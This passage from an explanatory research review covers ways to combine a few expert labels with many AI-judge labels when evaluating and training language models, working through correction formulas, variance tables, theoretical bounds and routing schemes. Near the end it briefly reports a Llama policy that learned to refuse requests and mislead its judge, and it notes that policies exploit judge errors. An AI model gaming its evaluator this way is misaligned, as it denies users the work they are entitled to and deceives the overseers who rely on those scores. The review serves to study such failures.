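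Li and colleagues also used the Gemma judges to train small policies for 100 steps. On an instruction-following test, the policy trained with the key-point judge rose from 84.8 to 87.1, while the one trained with the verdict-only judge fell to 83.7. The key-point judge also produced the better policy on two chat benchmarks scored by AI judges. But the human critiques came from a fixed collection, and no annotator commented on the new policies' answers.

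### A model expert and a human one

Claude Opus may be easier to imitate than a person because it applied one set of instructions to every output and its explanations were the kind of text that language models already write. Haiku and Opus also come from the same company and may share standards, which could help explain why the unimproved proxy did so much better on plans than on stories.

Opus's taste may also differ from a human editor's. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) introduced known flaws into 1,300 stories and asked models for feedback. The comments were specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed a story's biggest problem. *LitBench* (2025) tests how well judges predict human preferences between stories. Small reward models trained on such preferences beat the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both studies used models older than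 Opus 4.1.

People also disagree about what a story's biggest problem is. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the answer depends heavily on what the author intended, and that its reward models reflect the consensus of their annotators. A proxy trained on several editors' critiques would have to learn from conflicting advice, which Ye and Benton's proxies did not have to do. Their expert's feedback and scores varied considerably, but Ye and Benton acknowledge that human preferences would be more complex.

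Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. Results from runs with the same data but different random seeds varied noticeably, but less than results from different methods. Large differences, such as 8% versus 80% for stories, are therefore more reliable than small ones, such as 35% versus 39% for plans.

A trial with human experts would be expensive but possible. In the ultra-light setting, the first batch and one update would require experts to read 4,500 stories. At ten minutes each, this would take 750 hours, about three times the expert time that Meta used to evaluate its research plans. Writing the critiques would take additional time. Each further update of 1,500 stories would take ten readers at least three working days, and training would have to pause while they worked.

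## Combining a few expert labels with many AI labels

Ye and Benton used fresh expert labels to retrain the proxy. A developer can instead leave the proxy unchanged, estimate its errors from a small expert sample, and correct the results for those errors. This works well for measuring a policy's average quality, but correcting the reward that a policy trains on is harder.

### Correcting an average

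Suppose a developer wants to know how often experts would prefer model A's answers to model B's. An AI judge compares the two models' answers to 10,000 prompts, and experts compare them for a random 400 of those prompts. The corrected estimate is

judge's average on all items + (experts' average − judge's average) on the items both have labelled

The judge picks A in 62% of the 10,000 comparisons. On the 400 shared items, it also picks A in 62%, while the experts pick A in 55%. The estimate is therefore 62% + (55% − 62%) = 55%.

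That is the experts' own average. The AI labels change the estimate only when the judge's preference rate for A on the 400 items differs from its overall rate of 55%. If the judge had preferred A in 65% of the 400, those prompts would have suited A better than most, and the estimate would have been 62% + (55% − 65%) = 52%.

The AI labels thus reduce the chance error that comes from which items the experts happened to see. The size of the reduction depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree on individual items. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 400 items.

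| | Experts prefer A | Experts prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 194 | 54 |
| Judge prefers B | 26 | 126 |

If a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the experts' labels have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The expert label minus the judge's label is 0 for 80% of items, −1 for 13.5% and +1 for 6.5%. This difference averages −0.07 and has a variance of 0.20 − 0.07² = 0.1951. Dividing either variance by the number of expert labels gives the variance of the estimate, so the correction gives the same precision with 0.1951 / 0.2475, or 79%, as many expert labels.

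Plain correction trusts this judge too much, and a weighted version does better:

experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the shared items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is the covariance of the two raters' labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels, or 0.144 / 0.2356 = 0.61. The variance is then 0.2475 × (1 − ρ²), where ρ, the correlation between the raters, is 0.60.

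| Method | Variance per label | Standard error with 400 labels | Expert labels for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.2475 | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Plain correction | 0.1951 | 2.2 points | 315 |
| Best weighting | 0.1595 | 2.0 points | 258 |

The best weighting reduces the number of expert labels needed by about a third. These figures exclude the sampling error in the judge's average over 10,000 comparisons, which is about half a point. Using a million AI labels would remove most of this error but would not reduce any other.

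Raters who assigned these verdicts at random would agree on 51% of items, so an agreement of 80% may overstate how much of the experts' work the judge could do. The next table shows the savings at other levels of agreement, assuming both raters prefer A half the time.

| Agreement | Saved by plain correction | Saved by best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −20% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 90% | 60% | 64% |
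| 95% | 80% | 81% |

At 70% agreement, plain correction needs a fifth more expert labels than ignoring the judge altogether.

### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen items, no unbiased method is more precise than this one with the best weighting. They then worked out what the method can achieve when evaluating the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

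Their bound applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs are. In that case, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels the developer collects.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and mistakenly rejects ten right ones. In that case, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, which reduces the number of expert labels needed by 44%.

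An AI judge can have the same average as the experts and still save no expert labels. If the experts approve 90% of the answers and the judge approves 90% at random, its average is correct and it agrees with the experts 82% of the time. But the developer doesn't know that the average is correct, and finding out takes as many expert labels as measuring the model directly.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the greatest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, for which they used experts' comparisons of chatbot answers. The savings stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The savings were often much smaller on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the savings still stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

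The bound is a mathematical result, so it still holds even though these models are now old. It assumes that the judge is no more reliable than the model. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from twice the value of each expert label to eight times. A proof verifier might achieve this, because errors in proofs are easier to confirm than to find.

The bound also applies only to measuring an average score. It doesn't limit how much a policy can improve from a given number of expert labels, so it is compatible with the tenfold and twentyfold savings that Ye and Benton report for training.

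### From a corrected average to a corrected reward

Subtracting seven points from every score a judge gives would correct its average but not the differences between scores, which usually matter more in training. To improve the policy, the correction has to change which outputs score higher.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the training loss. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The DPO loss for a pair is lower the more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Their corrected loss is

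average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The developer calculates the first average over the large set of AI-labelled pairs and the second over the small set with both human and AI labels. The bracket is zero when the two labels for a pair agree; otherwise, the correction pushes the policy towards the answer the human preferred.

The weight w adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. For a human-labelled pair of answers, w is the probability of both answers under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. If each answer is twice as likely under the first model, the pair has a weight of four.

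The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Human preferences follow from an underlying score through the formula that reward models use, and some policy in the set being searched is optimal for that score.
- The answers that matter all have a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled data.
- The set of possible policies is not too complex.
- The AI and human labels disagree at a limited rate, ν.

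Under these assumptions, the trained policy's average human score falls short of the best possible by an amount of the order of

(1 / βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × error in w]

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the set of policies, β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and ε a lower limit on the weights and on the starting policy's probabilities. With human labels alone, the main term would be √(v/n). The correction multiplies it by √ν, so the closer the AI labels are to the human ones, the fewer human labels the developer needs.

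The formula omits constant factors that matter here. Taken literally, it would make each human label worth five at a disagreement rate of 20%. In the example with 400 expert labels, that rate reduced the variance only from 0.2475 to 0.1951.

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated the AI labels. They took a set of correct preferences, reversed 40% of them at random, and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In another experiment, a small Qwen model supplied the AI labels and a larger one stood in for the human. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's answers to reference answers.

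| Labels in training | Summaries | Chat | Chat, labels from two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.8% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| Mixed, uncorrected | 65.0% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| Mixed, corrected | 78.8% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| All correct | 80.4% | 68.0% | 83.7% |

With a fifth of the correct labels, the corrected policies came close to those trained on all of them. However, the first two columns don't test the method on systematic errors, because their labels were reversed at random. The third column involves a real judge's errors, but the larger Qwen model both supplied the "human" labels and graded the results.

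The experiments also don't include a policy trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. For estimating an average, plain correction at 60% agreement should be less precise than ignoring the AI labels. That may not hold for training, but without the comparison we can't tell whether the AI labels helped.

Xia and colleagues' second method has the judge compare the policy's new answers with the starting policy's during training, and uses human-labelled pairs to correct the estimated win rate. It doesn't assume an underlying score. Its guarantee depends largely on the product of the errors in the judge and the errors in the weights, so accuracy in one partly makes up for inaccuracy in the other. On summaries, this method raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, and giving the human labels extra weight raised it to 77.6%. With entirely correct labels, the win rate was 85.3%.

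### When proxy data can replace expert data

A correction subtracts the proxy's errors, but proxy labels may also contain information that would otherwise have to come from the expert. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which plentiful proxy data provably reduces the amount of expert data needed.

In their example, a student doctor and an experienced doctor see two patients in their twenties who describe recurring morning headaches in different words. The student puts both down to stress and recommends painkillers. The experienced doctor orders tests, because a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour. The student's advice is wrong, but he correctly recognises that the two patients have the same problem.

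The conditions, as the 2024 preprint states them, are:

1. The proxy and the expert group cases in the same way. The proxy responds identically to two patients exactly when the expert does.
2. Every response that the expert would give is one the proxy gives to somebody, even if to the wrong patients.
3. A small number of features is enough to describe all of these responses.
4. When the proxy responds to two cases in similar ways, the expert's responses to them are not wildly different.

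If all four hold, the developer can train a model on the proxy's preferences, freeze most of it, and use the expert data only to learn which response belongs to which group. Suppose 10,000 patients fall into 50 groups. The model learns to recognise the groups from the student's data, so the experienced doctor needs to supply only enough examples to correct the advice for each group.

Crowd workers with no medical training would violate the first condition. For example, they might prefer the same advice, rest and painkillers, for morning headaches and for headaches after a long day at a screen, which the doctor treats differently. Making the same change to the advice for all these patients would then be wrong for one kind of patient or the other. More crowd labels would not help, because they never distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues also think crowdsourced preferences are unlikely to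 meet the fourth condition.

In the proof, the number of expert labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features the model has to learn. Reducing the features from the hundreds or thousands in a general description of a prompt to the few in condition 3 could therefore save a great many labels. But the proof assumes that the developer has already learned the proxy's groups perfectly, and it compares numbers of labels that are sufficient, which may be more than are necessary. It is also hard to verify that an AI judge meets the conditions. Experts could look for pairs of prompts that the judge treats alike and they would not, but this could only reveal violations, not rule them out.

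Pooling the two kinds of data without such a structure does not work, because there is far more proxy data and the policy ends up close to what the proxy prefers. Even an unlimited amount of proxy data alone would teach the policy only the proxy's preferences.

### Dividing the items between people and models

A developer can send experts the items on which they are most likely to do better than the AI rater, rather than a random sample. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose this approach, which they call hybridisation. People and models rate items separately, and a rule determines whose rating to use for each item, for example based on the raters' confidence. The team also proposes rater assistance, in which a person sees an AI's criticisms or gets other help from it before deciding.

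Letting an AI rater label the items it is confident about and sending the rest to people can be more accurate than using either alone, because they find different items difficult. Suppose the AI is confident about 80% of items and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. People are right on 84% of the first group and 80% of the second. Splitting the items this way gets 92% right overall, compared with 88% for the AI alone and about 83% for people alone.

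| Who rates | Items rated correctly |
|---|---|
| People rate everything | 83% |
| The AI rates everything | 88% |
| People rate only the items on which the AI is unsure | 92% |

The best result here needs people for only a fifth of the items.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested both proposals on a fact-checking task in which raters marked AI-written sentences as correct or incorrect. Routing by confidence was more accurate than AI or human ratings alone. Ten further experiments varied what an AI assistant showed the human raters. The combined human and AI ratings were best when the assistant showed search results and selected evidence. When it also gave its own verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. Copying the AI's verdict removes the difference between raters that routing depends on.

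Fact-checking is a favourable case because researchers can establish the right answer and see which raters gave it. Experts disagree about stories and research plans, so it is less clear what counts as a better rating. The experiments measured the accuracy of the ratings, but not the quality of a policy trained on them.

Routing by confidence can also fail during training, because the judge may be confident about many of the mistakes that the policy learns to exploit. The experts would then not see those outputs. Dorner and colleagues similarly warn that judges that abstain when unsure can bias comparisons between models if abstention depends on how good the evaluated model is.

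A developer can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident. This sample is also needed to correct the average. In the example above, the AI is wrong on 40% of the items sent to experts but on only 12% of all items, so an error rate measured on those items alone would be far too high. If experts check every uncertain item and one in 20 of the confident ones, each confident item they check has to count 20 times.

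### Corrections fitted to an earlier policy

A correction describes the judge's errors on the outputs that the experts labelled. Suppose model A in the first example is the policy, and training continues until the judge prefers its answers in 75% of comparisons while the experts prefer them in only 50%. Applying the old correction of −7 points would give an estimate of 68% for the experts' preference. The developer would see a 13-point improvement even though the experts' preference had fallen by five points.

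The error can also run the other way. Suppose a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. An early policy gets the same 80 right and five more. It matches the key on 95 questions but is right on only 85, so the correction is −10. A later policy gets those 85 right and five more. It matches the key on only 90 questions, so the old correction gives it a score of 80. The corrected score has fallen from 85 to 80, even though the policy has improved from 85 to 90. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models better than itself in this way, and they conclude that a developer has to estimate the judge's bias separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction may not hold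 equally well for both.

Corrections for a known bias, such as a preference for length, can fail for the same reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length helped when length was unrelated to quality, but made judges worse at picking the best summaries in a dataset where human scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). Training can change whether the adjustment helps, because extra length may stop improving the answers.

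Weights like those of Xia and colleagues can adapt old labels to a new policy, but only if the new policy is close to the one that produced the labeled answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If training makes each word of a 100-word answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. A few pairs then dominate the correction. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

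Reweighting the expert labels can't help with a kind of output that the earlier policy never wrote. For example, the Llama policy in the experiments at Meta and Yale learned to refuse requests and mislead the judge. Expert labels on its earlier answers would not have covered this behavior.

Fresh expert labels solve this problem, and the developer can also use them to update the proxy. But each checkpoint needs its own sample. With 400 new expert labels at each of two checkpoints, and a judge as good as the one in the first example, the estimated change in the experts' preference has a margin of error of five to six points, even with the best weighting.
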